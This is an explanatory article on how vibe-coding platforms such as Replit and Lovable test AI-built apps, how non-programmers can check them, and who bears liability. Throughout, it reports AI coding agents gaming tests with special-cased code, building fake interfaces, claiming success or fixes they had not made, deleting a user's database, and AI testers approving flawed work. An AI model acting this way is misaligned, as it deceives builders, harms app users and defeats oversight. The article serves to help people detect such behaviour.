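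### How Replit's tester works

Replit announced App Testing in September 2025 (*Agent 3 Launch*). If the studio owner asks for a booking page, the main agent writes the code and then decides whether it has made enough changes to justify a test. If so, it writes a test plan, such as booking a place in Tuesday's class and checking that the name appears on the list.

The main agent passes the plan to a second agent, which starts with no memory of the earlier conversation beyond what it receives for this task. The second agent follows the plan in a real browser, and it can also read the app's logs, send requests directly to the server and look in the database. It returns a summary, which the main agent uses to repair what failed. The system discards the rest of the second agent's work.

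According to Catasta, Replit separated the two agents because an earlier version used one agent for both jobs, and the mixture of code changes and browser observations confused it. Replit didn't separate them to make the test more independent.

The testing agent mostly controls the browser by writing short programs, and uses screenshots when that fails. The written version of the talk describes a test of a to-do list with an Add button. The test types in a task with a unique name, clicks Add and checks that the task appears. Then it reloads the page and checks again, because a button that displayed the task without saving it would pass the first check.

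Even with the reload, the test doesn't show where the app stored the task. Some apps keep data in the user's own browser, where it survives a reload but nobody else can see it. A yoga customer might then see a confirmed booking that never reached the owner. The testing agent would have to look in the database or log in as another user to catch that fault.

Catasta says testing by writing programs is also roughly ten times cheaper and faster than working from screenshots, although Replit claimed only a threefold gain in speed in its launch announcement. Replit puts the median cost of a testing session at $0.20. According to *App Testing*, Replit's documentation for the product, the builder pays for testing as part of the agent's usage charges, and simpler tests cost less.

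According to the same documentation, the agent doesn't test after every request. App Testing works with only two types of web app, and it stays off in Lite mode. If the testing agent gets stuck, for instance at a Gmail login, it asks the builder to take over. If the builder doesn't answer within ten minutes, the agent skips that step, or ends the test if it can't continue without help. An owner who leaves the agent working while she teaches a class may come back to an app that is untested beyond that point.

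More testing would also make the product less pleasant to use. Catasta says that testing is still very slow despite Replit's improvements, and that users lose interest if the agent does nothing else. He prefers to run the tests while another agent keeps writing code.

### Faults it can catch, and faults it can miss

This design should be good at finding Potemkin interfaces. A dead button does nothing when the testing agent clicks it, and invented customers on the screen won't match the records in the database. That comparison wouldn't help if the coding agent had written invented records into the database, as Jason Lemkin's agent reportedly did. Still, a passing browser test is much better evidence that a feature is finished than the coding agent's unsupported claim.

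Automatic testing could also catch the gamed waiting list if the test plan said to book 13 people from new email addresses. The gamed code would pass if the plan said only to book one place and look for a confirmation. The main agent that misunderstood the rule or decided to get around it also chooses the plan.

Replit's testing agent starts with a fresh context, but it receives a plan based on the coding agent's understanding of what the owner wanted, including any misunderstanding. Sion and April's experiment suggests that this loses some of the benefit of a second agent. In their study, the fresh session that did better than the original one had started from the specification, before it saw any code.

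The builder can influence the plan. Replit's documentation advises people whose tests miss something to describe the app in more detail and name the critical sequences of steps. The owner could ask for a test of the 13th booking without knowing how to program. But she would need to think of it, and a report that all tests passed gives her little reason to.

Catasta points out that the testing programs can be saved and run again after later changes. This protects working features, but a saved test that the coding agent can read is as easy to game as the original, unless the test uses a different email address for the 13th booking on each run.

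Two agents running on the same model may also miss the same problems, and an AI tester can be too lenient. In March 2026, Anthropic described a similar design for long programming tasks, in which one agent builds and another evaluates. yx-yan's summary of that work reports that Claude was a poor tester without special preparation. It found problems, then talked itself into approving the work anyway. Anthropic responded by giving the evaluator detailed instructions, examples, and minimum standards for the work.

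Using a different model doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *Vibe Code Bench*, Tran, Nashold and colleagues (2026) had models from several companies build web apps from plain-language descriptions, then compared AI testers with human testers on 18 of the apps. The human testers clicked through the apps without seeing any code, and each pair agreed on 89% to 94% of the steps. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with the human testers on 86% of steps. GPT-5.2 agreed on only 36%, which is worse than tossing a coin, even though it tied for third among the 16 models at building the apps. A model that builds good software can be a bad judge of it, so a platform has to check its AI tester against people before trusting the results.

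Finally, the summary limits what the builder can learn from a test. The main agent gets only the testing agent's last message, so anything missing from that message will probably be missing from the report to the builder. Replit keeps a video of the session. If the owner watched it, she could see that the agent made one booking and stopped, and she could ask for the other 12. The video is more useful to her than the code would be, but Replit introduced automatic testing because its users didn't want to spend time checking. When testing runs as a background task, the recording is easier to overlook because Replit puts it in that task's own view, not in the main conversation.

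A browser test also can't show why a feature works. Replit offers automatic code review as well, and an AI reviewer might immediately notice a customer's email address in the booking code. Apparently no one has published figures on how often that happens.

### Does self-testing produce better apps?

The best independent evidence comes from Tran and colleagues, most of whom work at Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI models. Their benchmark has 100 app descriptions, half public and half reserved for the final test. Each app has 6 to 23 workflows, such as creating an account, writing a post and signing out. A model gets up to five hours to build each app. An AI tester then tries the workflows in a browser, and a workflow passes if at least 90% of its steps succeed.

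Models that used the browser more while building scored higher. Across the 16 models, the correlation between browser use and final score was 0.72, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The correlation was the same after the researchers allowed for how long each model had worked. The number of edits a model made to its code was almost unrelated to its score (0.09).

This could mean that testing makes apps better, but it doesn't prove it. A strong model may both test more and write better code, and with only 16 models it is hard to separate the two explanations. A more direct experiment would build the same apps twice with the same model, once with self-testing and once without. Apparently nobody has published one for Replit's App Testing or any other platform's equivalent.

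The source of the test plan also matters. Tran and colleagues found that when a workflow failed in an app that had started successfully, the most common cause was a missing feature (46.7%). The researchers' tests caught these omissions because they were based on the app's description. An agent that leaves out the waiting list the studio wanted may also leave it out of the test plan.

Problems with logging in or getting the right permissions made up another 20.4%. Apps that depended on outside services were also much harder to build. GPT-5.3-Codex, the best model in the paper, passed 71% of workflows for apps with no outside services but 30% for apps that needed both email and card payments. Only seven apps needed both, but a business app is quite likely to.

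These results are from March, and newer models score much higher. On 11 November, Vals AI's *Vibe Code Bench* leaderboard ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first with 93.8%, compared with 61.8% for the best model in the paper. Vals AI says that no model consistently produces apps that pass every test. The benchmark doesn't check security, so an app with a perfect score could still show every customer's phone number to strangers.

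A platform that uses one of these models may not match the model's score, because performance can depend on the software that gives the model tools and instructions. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scored 82.7% with the open-source system that Vals AI uses for most models, but 77.5% in Anthropic's own Claude Code.

Thorough testing is also expensive. Vals AI spends $10 to $20 to evaluate each app, which is 50 to 100 times Replit's median cost of $0.20 per session. The costs aren't directly comparable, because Vals AI tests a whole app and Replit's agent may run many sessions as an app grows. But a single Replit session presumably covers only a small part of what Vals AI checks.

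### Replit's own benchmark

Replit has also built a benchmark, *ViBench*, with the AI lab of the investment firm Georgian (Zhong, Vaezipoor and colleagues, 2026). Its tasks are drawn from 15 apps that people had made on Replit. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, produced a fully correct result on the first try 46% of the time, and GPT-5.2 did so 42% of the time.

Builders usually add to software that an agent has already written, as in the studio's app. In the same study, seven of the nine models did worse, and failed completely much more often, when they extended their own code than when they extended a clean reference app. A fault that testing misses can therefore harm more than the feature it is in, because the agent builds the next feature on top of it.

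Vaezipoor reports in *Vibe Check* that by May, Opus 4.8 passed 87.8% of the tasks and GPT-5.5 passed 86.5%. These scores cover 24 apps built from scratch, so they don't show whether the newer models still struggle with their own code. GPT-5.5 scores 69.9% on the Vals AI leaderboard, so the choice of apps and tests affects the score. Georgian also has a financial interest in the subject because it led a $400 million funding round for Replit in March 2026.

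ViBench uses an AI tester that controls a browser through code. ZenML's *Closing the Loop* (2026), a summary of Replit's evaluation methods, traces the design to Replit's earlier work on self-testing. The tester agreed with human experts on 99% of 1,082 steps, but it followed test plans that people had written. Replit made this measurement itself, and the tester in its product may have less time or use a different model. With a good plan, an AI tester can apparently carry out the steps nearly as reliably as a person, so the greater risk in App Testing is a plan that leaves out the 13th booking.

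It is still unclear how many broken features App Testing removes. In the earlier invented example, 30 of 100 features were broken, close to the rate Catasta reported. If automatic testing found and fixed 20 of the 30, an app with ten features would still have about a 65% chance of having at least one broken feature. That would be a great improvement overall, but many builders would still publish apps with something broken in them.

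### Experiments on real users

Replit also runs A/B tests on its customers, giving some the current version of its agent and others a changed one. According to ZenML, it does this for most changes that affect the agent. It compares whether people continue, what they spend, how satisfied they seem and whether they publish something. Some changes that looked promising in Replit's offline evaluations made things worse for users.

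ZenML's account gives no figures for any of these experiments, and it describes the results as hard to interpret. An agent that starts to cost less, for example, may have become more efficient or may have stopped doing something useful. A company that cut back on testing could see lower costs and faster results while its apps got worse.

These measures also depend on what users notice. The studio owner whose agent gamed the tests for her waiting list would probably seem satisfied, keep building and publish the app, so an A/B test would count her as a success.

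Another Replit system, Telescope, groups records of sessions with similar failures. It found a growing set of projects whose setup was failing silently, which the overall averages had hidden. An AI agent proposed a repair, engineers approved it, and it went live the same day. Telescope might also find Potemkin interfaces if users complain about them or the logs contain errors. The gamed waiting list would produce no complaints or errors until a class was overbooked.

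### What other platforms test

Lovable's approach is closer to ordinary programming. When a builder adds or changes a rule, such as a price, a limit or a permission, Lovable writes a small test for it without being asked. It runs the tests that cover the change before it reports the work as done. The studio's app should therefore get a test for its limit of 12 places per class.

Edge functions are an exception. These small programs run on a server, separately from the pages that users see, and Lovable tests them only on request. If the booking limit is in an edge function, the owner has to ask for a test, and she may not know that edge functions exist.

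The agent also writes these tests for its own work, and they have the weaknesses that Charoosaei and colleagues, among others, have measured. Automatic tests for every rule are still better than no tests.

Lovable can also test in a browser, but according to its *Test your app in a browser*, it does so selectively, after trying faster methods. The builder can request a browser test by writing something like "make sure it works". Lovable advises against asking for a large change and a browser test in the same message, because stopping a stuck test can lose the work from that step. It also warns that the testing agent can be unreliable with unusual file uploads and dragging, and has trouble with buttons with an icon but no text.

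By default, the browser test uses the account of whoever is signed in to the preview. That will often be the owner, so the test could miss a flaw that lets every customer see the customer list. An owner or administrator of the Lovable workspace can ask the agent to sign in as a particular customer instead, but only if the app uses Lovable's built-in system for accounts and data.

Base44, another app-building platform, offers a separate testing agent on all its plans, including the free one. It runs the tests in a browser, away from the live data. Each run uses credits, and having AI write a test uses about half as many as running one. According to Base44, scheduled and automatic runs are not yet available, so the builder has to remember to start each run. Every run starts with a new visitor who has no history, which gives consistent results but could miss a fault that appears only after 12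 people have booked.

| Platform | What it tests | Who chooses the tests | When they run | Cost to the builder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | App in a browser, with logs and database | Agent, guided by the builder's description | When the agent thinks it useful, except in Lite mode | Charged by effort |
| Lovable, small tests | Rules such as prices, limits and permissions | Agent | When a rule changes, but only on request for edge functions | No separate price listed |
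| Lovable, browser tests | Sequences of steps in the preview | Agent or builder | On request, and sometimes on the agent's initiative | No separate price listed |
| Base44 | Sequences of steps in a browser | Builder or AI | When the builder starts them | Credits |

Bolt is harder to compare. AgentBrisk, a website about AI agents, reports that by 2025 Bolt was claiming that automatically testing and reorganising the code reduced errors by 98%, a number AgentBrisk considers hard to verify. If the drop means that the app produces fewer red error messages, it also doesn't show whether the waiting list works.

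In *Test Pilot*, from the visual app development platform FlutterFlow, the builder chooses the tests and writes them in plain language, for example to add an item to a cart and check that the payment ends on the right page. An AI agent then follows the instructions in a browser. This avoids the main weakness of Replit's design because the coding agent doesn't decide what counts as a pass. But it brings back the work that Replit's users had refused to do, and the results cover only what the builder chose to test. If the builder writes a test for one booking, a pass shows only that one booking works.

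## What can a builder check without reading code?

The studio owner can find out what happens to the 13th customer by making the bookings herself. Most checks like this take only a few minutes, but together they can take a long time. In *Recursively Testing and Vibe Debugging a Google AI Studio Generated Vibe-Coded Database*, two people spent more than 56 hours testing and debugging a school-trip app, compared with a little over three hours of work by the agent.

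### Write down the right answers first

A check is only useful if the builder knows the right result. Before she opens the chat, she can write down her rules with example values.

| Situation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Tuesday's class has 12 bookings and a new customer books | Waiting list |
| Someone cancels | First person on the waiting list gets the place |
| A customer with a 10% discount moves up into a £12 class | Charge of £10.80 |
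| One place is left and a parent books two children | ? |

The last row has no answer because she hasn't decided. If she leaves it open, the agent will choose for her. The list also helps her notice omissions, which the marketers in Virk and Liu's study often missed. For example, if the agent forgets the class limit, the first row fails.

The school-trip specification in *Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* contained similar limits and examples, including a rule that restricted the app to pupils born after 2013. The agent reported that it had met all the requirements, but the testers found that only the calendar control enforced the birth-year limit. Anyone who typed the date could enter any year, even one in the future. The agent then reported that it had implemented and verified every correction, but the app still accepted future birth dates. The next version fixed the problem.

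The builder should tell the agent all her rules but keep some of the example values to herself. The withheld values then work like held-out tests, which *EvilGenie* found to be a decent but not foolproof way to detect plain hacks.

The builder also needs to repeat the checks after later changes. A conference scheduler built for *FlowCheck* was supposed to give each speaker only one slot. When the researchers asked for several speakers per slot, all three AI systems dropped the original rule, and nothing on the screen looked broken.

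### Try values the agent has never seen

A builder can expose special-cased code by trying almost any new value. If the owner fills a class from 12 new email addresses and then books from a thirteenth, the gamed waiting list fails on the first attempt. An accidental bug that affects only a few bookings can take much longer to find.

Suppose a fault affects a share *f* of the inputs customers enter. One random try misses it with probability 1 − *f*, and *n* independent tries all miss it with probability (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If *f* is 5%, the chance that 20 tries all miss is 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or 36%. The builder would need 59 tries to bring that chance below 5%.

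| Share of inputs affected | Chance that 20 tries all miss the fault | Tries needed to bring that chance below 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly 100%, as with special-casing | Almost none | 1 |
| 20% | 1% | 14 |
| 5% | 36% | 59 |
| 1% | 82% | 299 |

Well-chosen test values are much better at finding errors than random ones. If the £5 delivery charge wrongly applies to orders of exactly £50, a shop owner might enter hundreds of random orders without noticing, but a single £50 order would reveal the error. The best values to try are those at a limit and just above and below it, along with blanks, past dates and anything a customer could enter in two different ways.

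The calculation also assumes that the tries resemble what customers do. If the owner always books for one person, she'll never find a fault in bookings for two.

### Reload, switch device, switch account

Reloading the page shows whether the app has saved anything. In Lovable's version of the conference scheduler, the speaker list and the schedule both disappeared on reload. The builder should also check that the saved data comes back correctly. All three systems in the *FlowCheck* study built an image gallery that saved favourites by their position on the page, so after a reload the hearts marking them could appear on different pictures.

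The builder can open the app on a second device to find data that the app keeps only in one browser, such as a booking that appears on the owner's laptop but not on her phone.

A builder with a second account can copy the web address of her own customer list and open it while logged in as a customer, then again while logged out. She should also try a wrong password, because a login that never checks passwords would seem fine to anyone who typed the correct one. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026) describes a live app whose login code looked up the email address and let the person in without checking the password. A note in the code said to add the check later.

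Finally, the builder can look for the record where it should end up. Many platforms display the database as a table, where a booking under an unusual name is easy to spot. An email should reach a real inbox, and a payment should appear in the payment company's own account pages. The agent on the school-trip project reported that it had implemented and verified backups for Microsoft Access, but when the testers tried one, they found that Access couldn't open the files.

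### Questions and instructions for the agent

The builder can ask the agent which values it hard-coded, which services or records are mocks, which tests it changed or skipped, and what it hasn't tested. In Ghosh's puzzles, every model that had gamed a test admitted it when asked for a final report.

An admission is more useful than a denial because the builder can act on it. If the agent replies that card payments are mocked, she knows not to open for business. A denial gives her only the agent's word, and Claude Fable 5.2 has given explanations that its own code contradicted. Ghosh also asked right after a short task, whereas an agent that has been building for weeks may no longer have its early shortcuts in its context.

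A builder can also avoid some false claims by waiting until the agent has finished before reading its report. In a separate pilot of 40 runs, Ghosh found five in which Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote a report claiming that the tests passed before it had run them. The tests then failed, but all five reports were correct by the end.

Asking for the raw output leaves less room for this. *Agentic manual testing* describes Showboat, a tool Willison built that runs each command and saves it with its real output. He still likes to see a feature work for himself before releasing it.

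Adding a sentence to the prompt that forbids special cases nearly eliminated them in Ghosh's puzzles, but it may do much less elsewhere. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and found that a rule in the prompt reduced the average rate of reward hacking only from 60.2% to 54.0%. GPT-5.4's rate fell from 62% to 38%, while DeepSeek's rose from 51% to 59%, though that increase could be chance. *The VibeSec Reckoning*, an article by software engineers, similarly argues that telling an agent to be safe doesn't enforce security. The sentence is worth including, but the owner still has to test the result by trying to book the 13th place.

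### A second AI or a paid programmer

A second AI can read the code if the builder gives it access to the project, not just the first agent's account of the work. *BenchShield* (2026) asked a model to identify reward hacking from the task, the agent's transcript and the outcome. The model missed 65% of the hacks and wrongly flagged 62.5% of the clean runs. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) found that AI reviewers sometimes trusted the agent's account too much or dismissed a hack as ordinary poor engineering.

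Ghosh's AI judge did far better, catching all 55 gamed solutions and flagging only five of 202 honest ones. But the gamed solutions were plain special cases in single functions.

*FlowCheck* tested code that is more like a builder's app. It planted 30 faults in four web apps of about 300 to 900 lines and asked three models to find them, using three prompts. The best combination of model and prompt found 26, and most found far fewer. The prompt in the best combination listed the requested features and told the model to check boundary values, every type of user and every branch of the code. Even then, models sometimes identified a fault and then dismissed it. One reported that a favourites button did nothing for some users but concluded that this was intentional.

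Real apps are usually much longer. The 9,041 open-source vibe-coded projects that Deng and colleagues collected had a median of 8,254 lines of code, so 26 out of 30 is probably optimistic for a typical project.

*FlowCheck*'s own tool found all 30 planted faults. The user clicks on parts of the app to state, for example, that applying a discount code must change the total, and the tool checks the code for that link. This may suit the studio owner, but the faults broke rules that the researchers had already written in the tool's language. The tool also can't fully check apps built with React, one of the most common frameworks in vibe-coded projects, and the researchers haven't yet tested it with vibe coders.

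The results for security are more encouraging. Deng and colleagues ran four AI audits on each of 200 publicly deployed apps. Two security researchers then reviewed 20 of the apps without seeing the AI reports and found nothing the audits had missed. With a sample of 20, the true miss rate could still be as high as 15%. For each app, the audits used about 14 million tokens (the fragments of text that AI companies charge for) and 39 minutes of computing time. At an assumed average of $2 per million tokens, that is less than $30 per app.

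A builder who can't read code has no easy way to tell real faults from false alarms, and the audits produced many false alarms. Of 2,125 distinct candidates, only 1,186 (56%) were real. Deng and colleagues first had another AI agent try to exploit each weakness harmlessly on the live site. That left 1,287 candidates, and human reviewers confirmed 92% of them. The owner can do something similar by asking the second AI to show her each fault on a test copy of her app. If it reports that customers can see each other's phone numbers, it should be able to give her steps that make one appear.

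A report with no findings is harder to interpret. *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026) warns that the code may still be insecure, and recommends asking narrow questions and running the check more than once.

A paid programmer can also read the code and is probably better than an AI reviewer at noticing what is missing. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) compared human and AI reviews of the instruction files that developers write for coding agents. About 25% of the human comments concerned something missing, compared with 5% of the AI comments. In 78% of cases where both had reviewed the same AI-written file, the humans raised a concern that the AI had missed. Instruction files are not app code, so this evidence is only suggestive. Programmers also make mistakes, as the students in Wen and colleagues' study did.

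There appear to be no published prices or detection rates for programmers hired by non-programmers to check a whole app. If a reviewer reads 400 lines an hour and charges £60 an hour (both invented figures), an app of 8,254 lines would take about 21 hours and cost around £1,240. A review of only the login, permissions and payment code would cost much less, and the reviewer could start from the owner's list of rules.

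### When someone has to read the code

The missed-fault calculation covers only customers who aren't looking for faults. An attacker looks for them and needs only one input that works, so a security fault can matter even if no ordinary customer would ever trigger it.

Access rules are the clearest example. Deng and colleagues found access control faults in 64% of the apps they audited. They sampled only open-source projects made with Claude Code or Lovable, and many of the people who made them may have been programmers. In one app, the agent added a key check to a new group of server functions but left 11 older ones open. An outsider could call those functions directly even if every screen worked, and opening the customer list from a second account would not reveal the problem.

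Similarly, the app may show the right price and still accept a lower one from someone who alters the request before it reaches the server. Personal data can also be exposed without any visible sign. Another app in the study used the browser to store the keys to users' accounts on an outside service, encoded in a way that anyone can reverse. Behaviour under load depends on timing, so if the owner asks two friends to book the last place at the same moment and only one succeeds, the app may still have a fault that their timing didn't trigger.

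The agent had set up the school-trip app's database so that deleting one county would also delete its schools, classes and trips, possibly hundreds of records in seven other tables. Nobody had asked for this, and the agent hadn't mentioned it in its reports on the first two versions. The developer on the team noticed it when he examined the exported database code.

ISACA's *Is Vibe Coding Ready for Prime Time*, guidance from an association of IT auditors, gives a "green light" to internal tools, prototypes and dashboards, with light human review. But being internal is a rough guide at best, since an internal HR system can hold everyone's salary. A better question is whether the builder would notice the damage and could undo it.

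| Project | Are behavioural checks enough? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype with invented data, or a personal tool with no sensitive data | Yes | A fault mostly costs the builder time |
| Dashboard that reads a copy of non-sensitive data | Usually | The builder can compare totals with the original, which stays intact |
| Public website with no accounts, forms or payments | Usually | Nearly everything it does is visible |
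| Booking app with customers' names and phone numbers | No | Access rules and simultaneous bookings can fail out of sight |
| Shop that takes payments | No | The app decides what to charge and which orders count as paid |
| Health, financial, staff or children's records | No | A leak can't be undone, so the review should come before any real data goes in |

Some organisations will want to be stricter. Dave Chismon of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre wrote in March 2026 that AI-generated code currently poses intolerable risks for many organisations, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *RSA Conference*.

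A builder can reduce the amount of code that a programmer needs to read. If the studio sends customers to a payment company's page, the app never handles their card numbers, though it still has to record correctly who has paid. The owner can also avoid collecting birth dates or health notes she doesn't need. A programmer would then read the code for logins, permissions, payment records and counting the places in each class, while the owner tests the prices, the timetable and the waiting list herself.

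## Who bears the loss when the software fails?

When the studio's app books a 13th customer into a class of 12, that customer loses an evening and the studio refunds her £12. If the app also shows strangers the customer list, the loss is harder to price, and it falls partly on people who had no say in how the studio built the app. The model developer, the platform, the builder and the app user could each end up paying.

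| Party | What it can know about the faults | What it can do about them |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | How often its model games tests in evaluations, but not this studio's rules | Change the training, publish the rates |
| Platform | The code, the tests, the logs and the failures in many other projects | Test more, scan for open data, refuse to publish an unsafe app |
| Builder | What the app is supposed to do, and what appears on the screen | Test its behaviour, pay a reviewer, collect less data, decide not to publish |
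| App user | Almost nothing until something goes wrong | Withhold data, complain, claim compensation |

The platform is best able to see the special case in the booking code, though it may never check. The companies' contracts still leave most of the loss with the builder.

### What builders agree to

Lovable's *Terms of Service* (2026), in force since 15 August, make the builder "solely responsible" for reviewing and validating the AI's output. Lovable doesn't promise that the output will be accurate, or even that it will build or repair an app. It excludes liability for lost profits and business interruption, and limits its total liability to what the customer paid in the 12 months before the claim. An owner who paid $25 a month (an assumed price) over those 12 months could recover at most $300, and an owner on the free plan could recover nothing unless the applicable law requires more.

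Lovable also bars builders on its standard plans from entering bank account numbers, government identifiers and health information covered by US privacy law. Yet it lists HR platforms among the things its users make, and an HR system usually needs at least one of these kinds of data. A builder who enters such data anyway agrees to cover Lovable's losses from any resulting claim.

Replit publishes a table that divides duties between itself and its customers. Replit generates the code and handles backups, servers and the tools for rerunning tests after each change. The customer has to verify that the code is correct and secure, control who can see what, test whether attackers can break into the app and comply with privacy law. Replit tells customers to read what the agent wrote, because code that works may not be correct. It also suggests asking the agent to write tests and explain its reasoning,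 but this mostly gives someone who can't read code more reports from the same agent.

Replit has separate agreements for consumers and businesses. ConductAtlas' *Limitation on all categories of damages* quotes the September consumer terms, which exclude liability even for direct damages, as far as the law allows. Since August, those terms have also required individual arbitration of disputes unless the customer opts out in writing within 30 days, according to ConductAtlas' *Replit Terms of Service* (2026), a machine-written summary of the changes.

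Replit's February Commercial Agreement (2026) gives business customers a little more protection. Replit promises that the platform will perform broadly as documented and accepts liability for direct damages up to 12 months' fees. In return, the business must defend Replit if the business's use of the platform harms somebody else. If one of the studio's customers sued Replit over a leaked phone number, the studio might have to pay for Replit's lawyers as well as its own.

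An owner who builds on Lovable usually has no agreement with the developer of the model that wrote the code, and Lovable excludes liability for the model developer's failures. AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* includes Anthropic's terms for businesses that use its models through Amazon. Those terms require each customer to comply with the laws that apply to its own use.

People who use a coding agent directly do have a contract with its maker, but it gives them similar duties. Cognition's *Master Services Agreement*, which covers business customers of the coding agent Devin, leaves the customer to decide where output needs human review and disclaims all liability if the customer fails to review it. In its December 2024 terms for individuals, OpenAI also asked users to check output for accuracy, and capped its liability at $100 or the last 12 months' fees, whichever was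 greater.

### Selling to people who cannot do the review

StackBlitz (2025), the company behind Bolt, advertises app-making for everyone, "regardless of past coding experience". Amjad Masad has similarly said that "if you can use a computer you should be able to make software", and Contrary Research, the research arm of an investment firm, quotes him approvingly. Replit's head of AI says he can't trust users to make technical decisions, yet the company tells them in its documentation to verify the security of their code.

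People who can't code do make apps with these tools, so the advertising isn't necessarily false. But it is aimed at people who can't review the result, although the contracts are written for customers who can.

Replit says it wants customers to be free to build anything, and that this freedom leaves certain decisions to them. Only the customer knows who should have access to which records, or what counts as "fixed" in her business. This is a good argument for making her responsible for the limit of 12 places per class, but not for whether the login code checks passwords, because every business wants that. Lovable says it doesn't guarantee availability or security because it doesn't fully control the model and hosting companies it depends on, but the studio owner has even less control over them.

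### Who pays when the fix was not a fix

Suppose the owner reports the overbooking and the agent wrongly replies that it has fixed the waiting list. On a paid plan, she usually pays for that reply, and she pays again for the next attempt when another 13th customer turns up.

Replit charges by effort and tells customers that this way they pay only for the value they receive. It charges at a checkpoint, which it defines as the point where the agent has completed the work and implemented what the customer requested. If the agent reports a fix it hasn't made, the customer receives no value, but the computing still costs money. Replit's *Billing and refunds* leaves the customer with that loss. It says charges for using the agent are non-refundable because Replit has already spent the computing time. Replit also warns that disputing a charge through the bank can lock the customer's account.

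A business customer could argue that charging for functionality that doesn't exist breaks Replit's promise that its service will perform as documented. Nobody appears to have tested that argument in court, and the same documentation makes the customer responsible for verifying the code.

Replit does refund its own billing mistakes. After one on 11 July 2025, it promised to refund or credit all affected charges automatically, according to its *Effort-Based Pricing Recap*. Masad also promised Jason Lemkin a refund for the deleted database, but that case had made the news.

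Lovable deducts credits for each AI action "regardless of the outcome" and doesn't restore them when the output is wrong unless the law requires it. Lovable's *Credits Wasted / Used Without Consent* invites customers to ask for a credit if Lovable's own systems were at fault, as in an outage. Lovable's *I lost credits because the AI produced an error* recommends a free "Try to fix" button, although the August terms don't mention this exception. The button is meant for errors, so it may not help when a waiting list fails without producing one. Bolt's help pages describe its subscriptions as non-refundable.

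Some users have complained about bearing these losses. In a post on Replit's forum, *Where is the refund policy for bugs the agent creates*, a customer describes three days of a blank white screen caused by a bug the agent had introduced. The customer says that when they asked for compensation, support pointed them to the billing page. Another user replied that they had given up on Replit's agent and now used Claude Opus directly. B, a solo entrepreneur who doesn't code, guessed in a Product Hunt review that half of their Bolt tokens had gone on errors. These are individual complaints, and the token figure is only a guess, but they are consistent with the refund rules.

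If each attempt at a repair costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the average cost of a repair is *c*/*p*. At a hypothetical $2 per attempt, a fault that the agent fixes half the time costs $4 on average, and one that it fixes one time in five costs $10. The platform's income from the repair rises in the same proportion, but so does its computing bill, and frustrated customers leave, which limits how much it can gain from bad repairs. False reports of success also take up the builder's time, because she has to discover each failure before she can ask for another attempt.

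### Leaks that reached app users

App users can lose control of their personal data, though they don't pay for the repairs. In February 2026, The Register reported that a security researcher, Taimur Khan, had found an exam app built with Lovable that exposed the data of more than 18,000 people, many of them students. The app's access rule was reversed, so it blocked people who had logged in and admitted visitors who hadn't.

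Khan said Lovable had closed his first report without a response. Lovable said it acted within minutes of receiving a proper report. It also said it offers a free security scan before publication but leaves it to the user to act on the results. It added that the project included code Lovable hadn't generated and that the exposed database was not on its servers. Lovable thus held the builder responsible for acting on the scan, and the students learned of the problem only after the data had been open to strangers.

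Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, launched in January 2026. Its founder, Matt Schlicht, had said he didn't write a single line of its code. Within days, researchers at the security company Wiz found that anybody could read and change its database. The exposed records included private messages, about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million tokens, the secret codes agents used to prove their identity to the site. Anyone with an agent's token could have posted as that agent. Some of the messages also contained keys to accounts with other companies, which a stranger could have used at the owner's expense. Moltbook fixed the flaw within hours of Wiz reporting it.

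Nobody has shown that either case involved test gaming or a false success claim. Apparently no one had tested for these faults, and opening the data while logged out would have revealed both. But an app user can't tell whether a leak came from a gamed test or a missing one, and suffers the same harm either way.

### Product liability in the EU

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, the date by which member states must write it into national law. It counts software as a product, even when the software runs in the cloud. An injured person can claim compensation without proving that anyone was careless, but must still show that the product was defective and caused the damage.

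Under the directive, a manufacturer is anyone who develops a product, has somebody else design or make it, or markets it under their own name. A studio that offers customers its own booking app fits this definition even if an agent wrote every line. The owner's inability to read code is no defence. A manufacturer can normally escape liability if scientific and technical knowledge made the defect impossible to discover, but this is judged by the knowledge available to anyone, not by what the manufacturer knew.

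The platform's liability is less clear. It is the manufacturer of its own agent, and it may be liable for a defective component it supplied, such as a login system. A claimant could also argue that the platform developed the app. The directive's preamble excludes "mere source code" from the definition of a product, so the platform might argue that it supplied only code, which the builder turned into a product. That argument is weaker if the platform also hosts and runs the app. Because the rules cover only products released after 9 December, there are no rulings on this.

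If the studio and the platform are both liable for the same damage, the injured person can claim the full amount from either. A contract can't limit what they owe that person, so Lovable's 12-month cap wouldn't limit an injured customer's claim. But the platform might try to recover what it paid from the studio under a clause like the one in Replit's Commercial Agreement.

The bigger limitation is that the directive covers only certain kinds of damage. Only individuals, not companies, can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property, or the destruction or corruption of data that they don't use for work. A purely financial loss doesn't qualify, nor does a breach of privacy by itself.

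| What happens to the studio's customer | Claim under the directive? | Claim under data-protection law? |
|---|---|---|
| She travels to a class that turns out to be full | No | No |
| The app shows her phone number to strangers | No | Yes, if it causes her damage |
| The app overheats a hot yoga room and she is injured | Yes | No |
| The app destroys her private practice videos | Yes | Possibly |

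In the first case, she can ask the studio for her money back under ordinary contract law. The studio owner can't use the directive to recover lost bookings or the cost of repairs, because those are business losses.

The directive covers products supplied in the course of a commercial activity, so it probably doesn't apply to a hobby builder who gives a free app to friends. It also exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside such activity. But a free app can still be commercial. The studio's app may be free to download, but it serves a business that sells yoga classes.

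The directive doesn't apply in Britain, where it is uncertain whether the existing product liability law covers software on its own.

### The builder's duties when the app holds personal data

For most booking apps, data-protection law matters more than product liability. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the similar UK law, whoever decides why and how to use personal data is its controller, so the studio is the controller of its customer list. The law exempts purely personal or household activity, which includes a family's private chore app but generally not a hobby app that collects strangers' email addresses.

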